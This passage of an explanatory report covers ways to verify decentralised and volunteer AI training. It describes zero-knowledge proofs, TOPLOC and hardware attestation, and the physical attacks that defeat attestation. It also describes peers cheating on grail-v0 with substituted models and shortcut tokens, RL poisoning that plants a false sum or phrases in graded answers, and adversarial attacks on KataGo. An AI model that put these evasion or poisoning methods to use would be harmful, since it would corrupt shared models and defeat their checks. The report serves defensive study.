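The proof also follows the GPU's rounding instead of converting everything to integers. This rules out Freivalds' test, because A × (B × r) and C × r add numbers in different orders, and rounding would make the two results differ even for an honest company. For now, the design instead checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. Cryptographers are studying proofs for rounded arithmetic, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026).

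If 1% of the entries are wrong, the auditor's chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. But if only one entry is wrong in a matrix with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, the auditor has about a 0.014% chance of finding it, while Freivalds' test would detect it almost every time.

The costs below are for a run with 405 billion parameters, 100,000 steps and a budget of $100 million.

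| Task | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results identical every time | 1.6–8.2% more training time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% more training time | Estimated for optimised software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Proving one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimated |
| All the proofs in a typical audit | $326,000 | Estimated |

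Peigné and colleagues therefore measured only the overhead of preparing for an audit. They calculated the overhead of the proofs themselves, assuming that a GPU can prove a million elementary checks per second, which they admit may be optimistic.

However, in their measurements, the settings that gave identical results cut communication speed by 64% to 89% when several GPUs shared the matrices within a layer, as is common in large runs. The researchers propose custom software to avoid this slowdown but haven't built it.

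Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. zkDL proved the backward pass for 10 million parameters, but only in integer arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues call the floating-point proof their riskiest milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029, which seems ambitious for a plan with so many untested parts.

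### How much checking is enough

The low price and the strongest detection figures are based on different amounts of checking. The $326,000 audit includes complete proofs of only ten steps and about 10,600 checks of single operations or small groups of layers. The paper's main security estimate assumes that the auditor samples 1,000 steps. If 1% of all steps were bad, a sample of that size would miss all of them in only about one in 23,000 audits. The paper puts the cost of 500 to 1,000 random challenges at $7 million to $14 million in the worst case, or up to 14% of the training budget.

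Even with 1,000 sampled steps, a single bad step among 100,000 would escape detection 99% of the time, as with replay. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and make a good case that sampled proofs may become computationally practical, but sampled proofs lose the main advantage of a full proof over replay.

Sampling is better suited to enforcing a limit on total computation, which is the paper's first intended use. A company that secretly trained on twice its declared data would have to use undeclared text in half its steps. Seven random checks would expose this more than 99% of the time. Peigné and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

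Volunteers' computers would be harder to audit than one company's data centre because the auditor would have to install a tamper-resistant device on every contributor's connection. The paper leaves training across several sites with different owners as an open problem. The design also excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

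### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the program it is running, is an alternative that takes less computation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the chip loads a program, it hashes the code, signs the hash and encrypts the program's memory so that the computer's owner can't read or alter it. A validator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved training program.

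The chip runs the program at close to normal speed. Xia and colleagues cite a system that stores intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats random parts of the work on trusted hardware, which added 11% to 36% overhead to training. But the validator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Peigné and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for international agreements, since only a few companies make such chips. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years.

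Physical attacks are a more immediate problem for community training. In 2025, academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks that place a small circuit board between a processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value every time, so an attacker can learn secrets by watching for repeats. TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover signing keys from recent Intel server processors. An attacker with such a key can forge statements that the chip ran programs it never ran, and TEE.fail showed that this could also defeat the protections on Nvidia GPUs.

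Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their protections cover. This is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where the attacker is a remote customer. In a community training run, the potential attacker owns the computer and can open the case, so attestation would stop lazy owners but not a determined saboteur.

### A valid proof over bad data

A trainer could produce a valid proof of training on the mislabelled, all-sunny road photographs, or on text that included the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues. Keeping the data secret makes these faults harder to find, because outsiders can't look through it.

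They can, however, ask the trainer to prove some of its properties. Akgül and colleagues' system commits to each document's source and licence and keeps a running count of how much training text comes from each source. Its proofs can enforce limits on these amounts. The same counters could presumably enforce a minimum, such as requiring at least 2% of photographs to come from a collection taken in snow. But the proof would rely on the collection's label, so somebody would still have to confirm that the pictures showed snow.

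A public classifier could do part of that job. Peigné and colleagues suggest running one inside the proof on a random sample of the committed data, then proving what share it flagged. Under the statistical bound they propose, a sample of 1,000 items gives the share to within about 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That would be enough to confirm that a fifth of the photographs show snow, if the classifier is accurate, but not to find anything as rare as the 250 poisoned documents.

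ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, is more flexible. The trainer commits to the data and the model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the two, such as the number of photographs with a particular label.

Liang and colleagues test the finished model without using the training data. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. The trainer can't tune the model to these sequences because the auditor chooses them after the commitment. For the main operations on a 512-token sequence, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. This time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

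This can reveal whether the model handles rare conditions, but not how the trainer produced it. An auditor could choose text in a rare language and require the model's loss on it to be below a set level. But the auditor has to think of the condition first, so this test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger.

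## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on text generated by untrusted machines

In the runs described so far, the training data existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, a language model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A rollout is an answer, or a sequence of actions, that a model generates and then trains on. If untrusted peers generate the rollouts, they write the training data, so nobody can inspect it or commit to it in advance.

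*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Anyone with a suitable machine could generate rollouts, while the company's own machines did the training.

### Why the work spreads easily

Generating rollouts takes most of the computation. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computation to generate rollouts as to train on them, and *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) reports that recent large runs use 80% to 84% of their GPUs for generation. Each peer can generate rollouts alone and send back only text. At 4 bytes per token, a 10,000-token answer takes 40 kilobytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for a Covenant-72B peer's compressed update. Generation also needs less memory than training, so consumer GPUs can take part.

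The new parameters still have to reach every peer. In INTELLECT-2 they totaled 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to send. To avoid waiting for the transfer, Prime Intellect let peers use a version of the model that was two or more rounds old. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on answers from versions up to four steps old worked as well as using the latest version.

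Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that steps in reinforcement learning are so small that about 99% of parameters stay the same after rounding to 16 bits. Sending only the changed parameters cut the traffic more than 100-fold and still gave peers exactly the same model.

### One rollout from start to finish

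1. A peer downloads the current model and checks its SHA-256 hash.
2. A formula picks the peer's questions from its address, the training step and the number of submissions it has already made for that step. The peer can't choose easy questions, because a validator can repeat the calculation.
3. The model writes its answers. Each prompt also asks it to think for a certain number of tokens, such as 4,000.
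4. The peer's machine marks the answers. A correct mathematical answer earns 1, as does a program that passes all its tests, and anything else earns 0. The marking program then subtracts 0.0003 for each token above or below the requested length.
5. The peer uploads the answers and rewards, with a proof that it used the right model. Validators check a random sample of the submissions. If one fails, they reject it, and the peer incurs a penalty and has to leave the run.
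6. The training cluster collects 16 answers to each of 256 questions, updates the model eight times and sends out the new version.

The updates use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all have the requested length. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

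Peers can't send a harmful gradient in this system because they don't send gradients. But they do report their own rewards, and the only check on rewards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe is whether each reward falls within an allowed range. A peer that reported 1 for a wrong answer would pass this check.

### Small gains for a strong model

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The new training used 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 Python programming problems.

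| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

These gains are small. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a gain of 2.2 percentage points is less than one question. The model also didn't learn to keep to the requested length. The run is better evidence that the system works than that it improves the model.

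### TOPLOC: proving which model a peer used

A peer could save electricity by running a smaller model. An exact hash of the model's internal values would expose this, but it would also reject honest peers whose GPUs round differently. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed a proof that tolerates small differences:

1. At every 32nd token, the peer takes the output of the model's last layer before it becomes word probabilities. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The peer keeps the 128 largest and their positions, because rounding affects large values less than small ones.
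2. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores the coefficients. With only two points, say a value of 5 at position 1 and 7 at position 2, the polynomial would be the line 3 + 2 × position. The peer would store 3 and 2 instead of four numbers.
3. The validator runs its own copy of the model on the finished answer, finds the 128 largest values and compares them with those from the peer's polynomial.
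4. Computers store each value as a scale (the exponent) and a set of digits (the mantissa). The validator rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the remaining values differ too much on average.

Checking text can be up to 100 times faster than generating it. A model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. The validator already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens together. It still needs the full model and a GPU with plenty of memory, as *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out.

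The proof takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while storing all the last-layer values for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The proof for a 10,000-token answer takes about 80 kilobytes, twice the size of the text. Producing the proofs slowed generation in INTELLECT-2 by only about 1%.

In Ong and colleagues' tests, TOPLOC classified every run correctly. Honest runs with different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 of the 128 exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. But the group set the limit of 38 mismatches after studying the errors in some of these tests, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that TOPLOC will do as well on new models or hardware. TOPLOC also has trouble detecting slight fine-tuning, and 8-bit and 16-bit calculations differ only slightly.

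### Proving who wrote the answer

TOPLOC shows that the right model processed an answer, but another model could have written it. A peer can have a small model write the text, then run the large model over it once to produce a valid proof.

INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also check the probability that the correct model assigns to each token. A small model often picks tokens that the large one would assign very low probabilities, which produces a cluster of values near zero. Another check stops peers from cutting answers short to save electricity. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model assigned a probability above 10%.

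But a peer could still generate 20 answers to a question and choose which one to submit. Each answer would come from the right model and pass these checks.

Fanucci and El Hassani close most of this loophole by fixing the random numbers. A language model normally chooses each token by combining its probabilities with a random draw. If the coordinator sets the draws in advance, a peer that follows the rules can produce only one answer for each assigned slot. The training machine repeats each choice and compares the tokens. In laboratory tests, honest peers matched more than 98% of the tokens for which the model had a real choice. A model compressed to 4 bits matched about 85%, below the required 90%. Where the choices differ, the system trains on its own token instead of the peer's.

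Peers can still withhold a whole group of answers, though they lose the payment for it. Fanucci and El Hassani don't claim that their checks catch every attacker who stays within the limits. They tested the method on Bittensor by training a 9-billion-parameter model for 11 days on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 accounts. The training machine replaced 1.21% of the tokens.

### Cheating on grail-v0

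Templar Research's *grail-v0*, written by Erfan Miahi of Covenant AI, describes another system on Bittensor. Its proof takes the 32 largest values at a token, rounds them coarsely, multiplies them by random coefficients and adds them up. The result is 4 bytes per token, compared with about 8 for TOPLOC. A validator checks 16 tokens, and a random guess would have about a 1 in 2¹⁴⁸ chance of passing.

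The attacks Miahi encountered in early use didn't involve guessing. In one, a small model wrote the answer and the correct model produced the proof. In another, the peer altered the first few tokens to include a shortcut or the solution, so the model no longer had to reason and its answers became much shorter. He added checks on the token probabilities of the whole answer and of its opening. This experience is useful evidence because paid participants have a reason to look for gaps in the checks.

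Validators for grail-v0 recalculate the rewards, a check that INTELLECT-2 lacks. But the system trains on new rollouts while validators are still checking them, so a previously trusted peer could influence about six minutes of training before being banned. Miahi reports that training on unchecked rollouts didn't destabilise learning, but a backdoor might not destabilise it either.

Honest answers occasionally fail the probability check, so grail-v0 bans a peer only if many of its answers fail. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) calculates the effect of false alarms when a peer that fails an audit loses all its unpaid earnings. If honest owners will accept losing 1% of their income and audits detect 90% of the cheating they examine, at most 0.9% of audits on honest work can give a false alarm. Auditing more often doesn't help, because it also penalises more honest peers.

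To discourage Sybil attacks, grail-v0 pays each peer in proportion to the fourth power of its output. An owner who splits one peer's output equally between two peers earns an eighth as much in total. The rule also heavily favours large operators. The top peer generated more than 7,000 rollouts in six minutes, compared with 128 for a single A100 running the standard software, so it would earn about nine million times as much. Small contributors therefore have little reason to join, and a few owners could end up generating most of the training data.

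The main experiment raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 12.7% to 47.6%. A conventional run did about as well, but Miahi made only one run of each kind for this comparison.

### Harmful answers that earn full marks

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a company runs GRPO on its own machines, answers are marked automatically, so there are no human preference labels for an attacker to falsify. Untrusted peers can attack in another way, by submitting correct answers with harmful content added. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so training reinforces the harmful content along with the solution.

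*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this with four peers, one of them malicious. Each peer trained its own 1.5-billion-parameter model on all four peers' answers. The researchers tried two defences: rejecting answers with any token outside the model's 50 most likely choices, and having a 14-billion-parameter language model judge each answer.

| Planted behaviour | Effect on honest peers' models | Probability check | Judge |
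|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost all answers after 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false sum (2 + 2 = 5) | About 90% success | Didn't stop it | Didn't stop it before round 50, but the models then unlearned it |
| An unwanted code library | More than 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Didn't stop it | Didn't stop it |

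The false sum passed the probability check because 5 is a plausible token there for a small model. The long answers passed because the trained model had generated them, and the attacker had submitted the longest correct ones. Fixing the random numbers, as Fanucci and El Hassani do, should make such selection much harder. A strict length limit would also help.

The judge accepted only about 75% of correct reference solutions, and 3.75% of answers with the planted phrase. A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the reference solutions but also 37% of answers with the phrase. As with robust averaging, stricter filtering can discard useful work. Blagoev and colleagues advise against rejecting answers just because their rewards are unusual, because a model still learning a task needs its few lucky successes. They also warn that some languages and tasks may have no competent judge.

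These results don't give success rates for INTELLECT-2, which had different checks and a much larger model. INTELLECT-2 assigned the questions, which would have hindered the false-sum attack because it relied on the attacker choosing suitable ones. But the attackers in the experiments didn't try to evade the defences, and attackers who did might succeed more often.

### Genuine answers to a narrow set of questions

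A rollout can pass every check and still teach the model nothing about rare conditions. About 91% of INTELLECT-2's tasks were mathematics and the rest were Python, because a program can grade both. Writing a program to grade advice for tact is much harder.

With GRPO, a model also learns little from tasks it almost never gets right. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts will fail about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). Every correctness reward is then zero, so the group gives no information about how to solve the problem. INTELLECT-2's developers used a smaller model to filter out problems that were too easy or too hard, and then discarded groups with no differences in reward during training. These steps make training more efficient, but they give the model less practice at its weakest skills.

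The evidence on whether such training helps with other tasks is mixed. INTELLECT-2 improved slightly on science questions, but its instruction-following score fell by 1.9 points. Jaghouar and colleagues think the fall probably came from training only on mathematics and code. In a different setting, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that GRPO tended to reduce the variety of attacks a model produced. A model trained to resist those attacks could then be vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

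Fanucci and El Hassani report that their 9-billion-parameter model improved on all eight tests that they had kept out of training. They trained it on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, code, following instructions and using tools. The wider range of tasks may explain why it did better than INTELLECT-2, but the two runs also used different starting models and training methods.

Prime Intellect has invited volunteers to contribute new kinds of task. These could broaden the training, but each kind needs its own program to mark answers, and a faulty program would reward wrong answers even if every peer were honest.

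## KataGo: a volunteer-trained Go program and the positions its training left out

KataGo is a free program that beats the best human players at the board game Go, and volunteers' computers generate most of its training data. As in INTELLECT-2, peers run the current model and the organisers do the training, but KataGo's peers send in games that the program has played against itself. Researchers later found positions that KataGo badly misjudged, although no volunteer had cheated.

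In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

### How volunteers train the program

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and how likely each player is to win. A search program then tries out those moves and the likely replies, and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, KataGo's creator explains that the program plays better with search than the network does alone. The network can therefore improve by learning to predict what the search will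 choose:

1. A volunteer's computer downloads a recent network and plays both sides of a game, searching before each move.
2. It uploads the game, with the search results and the final score.
3. The organisers train the network to predict the search's choices and the winner.
4. Volunteers' computers download the new network and play more games.

The run began in November 2020. By July 2026, according to KataGo's website, 1,413 users had uploaded more than 95 million training games. Fifteen of those users supplied about 62% of the games, and only 30 users uploaded any in the most recent week.

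### Accounts, versions and an honest fault

KataGo's published checks are light. Contributors create an account and confirm an email address, and their username appears on every game they send, which makes bad data easier to trace. SAI, a similar Go project, requires accounts because people had sometimes uploaded wrong data to an older project, Leela Zero. But an email check does little against a Sybil attack, since one person can have many addresses.

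KataGo's server also rejects games from outdated versions of the software, and the website asks volunteers to report games that look odd. Some volunteers' computers play rating games between different networks, which should show whether a new network has become weaker overall. The website doesn't mention anything like replay or TOPLOC, so a volunteer who altered the program might be able to send false games for some time.

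In 2025, KataGo's version check required every honest contributor to run a faulty version for about two and a half weeks. KataGo released version 1.16.0 in April, and on 16 May the server stopped accepting games from older versions. On 4 June, the website asked contributors to upgrade again because 1.16.0 could produce invalid numbers and "biased data".

Some contributors' programs crashed in games with a very lopsided score or an extreme komi, the points White receives for moving second. The developers' best guess, given in the KataGo release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), is that some values inside the network had grown too large for the 16-bit numbers that many GPUs use, which go no higher than 65,504.

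Crashes can bias the data even if every uploaded game is genuine, because they are more likely to cut off unusual games before the computer can send them. Replaying the uploaded games would not show which games are missing.

KataGo's *Distributed Training*, a release note, also describes an older fault that the developers believed was limiting the variety of self-play games. Their fix made the random variation in komi more consistent, and they expected it to help most on small boards.

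### Why 95 million games leave gaps

The same program plays both sides, so both sides avoid moves that it rates as bad. Positions that can arise only from those moves therefore rarely appear in the training data:

chance of a sequence = chance of its first move × chance of its second × …

The number of games alone is a poor guide to which positions they cover. Suppose a position requires a particular sequence of ten moves. If the program chooses each move half the time, the sequence will occur in about one game in 1,000, or 93,000 of the 95 million. If it chooses each move 10% of the time, the sequence will occur in one game in ten billion, and there is less than a 1% chance that any of the 95 million games will include it. The real chances are higher, because several sequences can lead to the same position and KataGo varies its openings.

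Self-play can also preserve a mistake when an unusual position does come up. Suppose the network rates a group of stones as safe when the opponent could capture it. The opponent uses the same network, so it probably won't try to capture it. The group then survives, and the result doesn't correct the network's estimate.

Go programmers knew about such blind spots before anyone built an attack around them. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a famous Go problem from the early 1700s with shapes so unusual that earlier programs almost completely failed to understand it. Wu trained a network on games that began from that position, and within a week it found promising moves that he hadn't seen in any earlier analysis.

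Board size causes a similar problem. KataGo's *Extra Networks* reports that the official networks start to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 lines wide, while a network that a volunteer trained on large boards plays well there. Extra training can fix a weakness like this once somebody has noticed it.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*) looked for gaps that nobody had noticed by training an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. (This is a different group from the one that studied backdoors on Southwest planes.) The adversary began with random parameters and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The group needed to run that network on positions they chose, but didn't need to see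 the network's parameters.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly, so it started against an early KataGo network that didn't search. It then faced stronger networks and more search as it improved.

The first adversary exploited KataGo's passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search sometimes passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. The adversary then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games this way, and training it took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The group added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

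Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It found what they call the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo fails to protect the ring, and the adversary captures it.

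KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring, too late to save it.

The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
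|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. More search helps, but it isn't a practical fix, because ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. That test had only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

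The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. These players therefore can't be ranked in a single order of strength. Rating games between KataGo networks would probably not expose the weakness, because neither network plays to exploit it.

People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

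Other strong Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Humans using the strategy have since beaten both, along with other leading programs. An attacker could therefore practise on an open program and use what it learned against a closed one.

### Adding the missing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions based on the cyclic attack to start 0.08% of self-play games. Go players online found more examples, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

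This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network using 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000. It still used a ring, with slightly different moves.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The attacker could adapt, so each defended program faced newly trained adversaries as well as old ones.

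They also discovered the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring. The adversary leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but it can't, because the superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives.

The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which KataGo becomes superhuman. Training the attack took 6% as much computation as training that network. The attack became less effective when KataGo searched further ahead, as expected for a mistake that takes only a few moves to play out.

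The gift attack shows that a rare condition can look familiar. Similar arrangements of stones occur in ordinary games, where superko usually makes no difference. KataGo's network had information about which moves superko forbade, but it still misjudged the few cases where the rule mattered.

### Training against one attack after another

The second defence was iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat the adversary. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, so its training included far more attacks than KataGo's public run did.

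With enough search, the program usually learned to beat adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 visits per move. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. This adversary had used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked.

Both adversaries again used rings. They varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. These changes made little difference to a human defender but were enough to defeat the program. Producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them, so many more rounds would take a lot of computation.

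### Replacing the network's architecture

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to replace KataGo's convolutional network. In a convolutional layer, the value at each point depends on nearby points, so information can take many layers to travel around a large ring. KataGo also has some components that combine information from the whole board, but a vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly.

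They estimated that their program reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78% of games to a newly adapted cyclic adversary, even at 65,536 visits. It also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

The table compares the newly trained attacks on all three defences. The 27% result comes from the researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

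| Defence | Program's search per move | New attack | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 visits | Gift | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | Cyclic | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 65,536 visits | Cyclic | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | Cyclic | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | Cyclic | 81% |
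| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | Cyclic | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | Cyclic | 78% |

The May 2024 network did worse than the December 2023 one at 65,536 visits, although KataGo's developer had added positions from the newest attacks in February. The added positions had therefore not removed the problem. The researchers used a different adversary against each network, so the result doesn't show that the added positions made KataGo weaker.

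The defences did make attacks harder to train, especially against programs that searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. They suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but nobody has shown how large the collection would have to be.

### Networks from 2026

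KataGo has become stronger since those tests. In April 2026, the public run began using a new large network from an outside contributor and the company ZhiziGo. The project released a transformer network that summer. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, adopted it and reported stronger analysis with fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

Nobody appears to have published a test of newly trained adversaries against these networks. Making fewer mistakes in ordinary fights is weak evidence that they can resist attack, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first cyclic adversary beat it. The earlier transformer's losses are another reason for caution, although the new one has a different design and was trained on several more years of added positions.

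In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved.

### Missing data, architecture or self-play

Wu's main explanation is that rings are too rare in the training data. The network learns from ordinary groups, and its rules of thumb can fail when a group loops back on itself. For example, players can often tell whether an eye is real by checking who controls the points diagonally next to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this test can still keep the group alive.

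Adding examples corrected most of the old mistakes, which supports this explanation. But KataGo's network seems to need many examples of each variation, while a human can often understand the idea after a few. Rings differ in size, in the number and kind of eyes, and in how much empty space they and the groups around them have. If ten such features mattered and each had four possible values, there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. If 0.08% of all 95 million games had begun from attack positions, that would be only about 76,000 games, or one for every 14 combinations.

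The evidence that architecture matters is mixed. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the cyclic attack, their design cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But a recorded attack can't adapt to a new defence, and KataGo had learned to resist the original attack before new ones beat it. Architecture may affect how easily a network learns about rings, but the vision transformer's defeats suggest that convolution isn't the main cause of the weakness.

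Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because all the vulnerable programs they discuss appear to have used it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which has worked in the video game StarCraft II. However, Ju and colleagues tested networks that had learned without self-play, from a million games between strong human players, who also rarely make large rings. The convolutional network was still vulnerable.

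Positions missing from the training data therefore seem the best explanation for how the weakness arose. Self-play makes it worse because the program's opponent always has the same weakness. The failed repairs show that the network also generalizes poorly from one ring to others, so adding a few examples of each new attack is unlikely to be enough.

### What more volunteers could not fix

KataGo could acquire this weakness without anyone cheating, and replaying every uploaded game would not have revealed it. More volunteers would have helped only slightly, because their computers all ran the same program. If a sequence occurs once in ten billion games, as in the earlier example, doubling the number of games from 95 million to 190 million raises the chance of seeing it from about 1% to 2%. A filter that rejected strange-looking games could have left even more positions out of the training.

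People who did something other than run the standard program were more useful. The researchers trained opponents with different goals, and Go players looked for new kinds of ring by hand. Once the organisers had the positions these people found, they could have every volunteer's computer start some games from them. Starting 0.08% of games this way would mean only about 106 games a week, at the July 2026 rate of about 133,000.

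## Waterbirds and chat-trained models: good averages, poor results on rare cases

Researchers found KataGo's blind spots only after training a program to look for them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead made certain images rare on purpose, to measure how well trained models classify them. They built their image set, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or forest. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land.

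Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land. The other group sizes in the table follow approximately from the 95% split.

| | Over water | Over land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of these images correctly but misclassify every waterbird shown in a forest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

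### The average and the worst group

Ordinary training tries to make this number as small as possible:

sum over all groups of (group's share of the images × group's average loss)

Worst-group training, which researchers call group distributionally robust optimization, uses a different number:

the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 on waterbirds over land and 0.1 on the other three groups. Its average loss is about 0.12, because waterbirds over land make up only 1.2% of the images. A second model has a loss of 0.2 on every group. The first model is better than the second under the ordinary objective (0.12 against 0.2) but far worse under the worst-group objective (2.0 against 0.2).

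To train with the worst-group objective, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight, raise the weights of groups with high losses as training proceeds, and scale the gradients by these weights. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, but someone has to label every training image with its group.

### Longer training, stronger penalties and early stopping

The group trained the same network in three ways: for 300 passes through the data, until it made no errors on the training images; with a strong penalty on large parameters, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual images; and for a single pass. The table gives percentage accuracy on new images.

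| Training | Ordinary objective: average | Ordinary objective: worst group | Worst-group objective: average | Worst-group objective: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until no training errors | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
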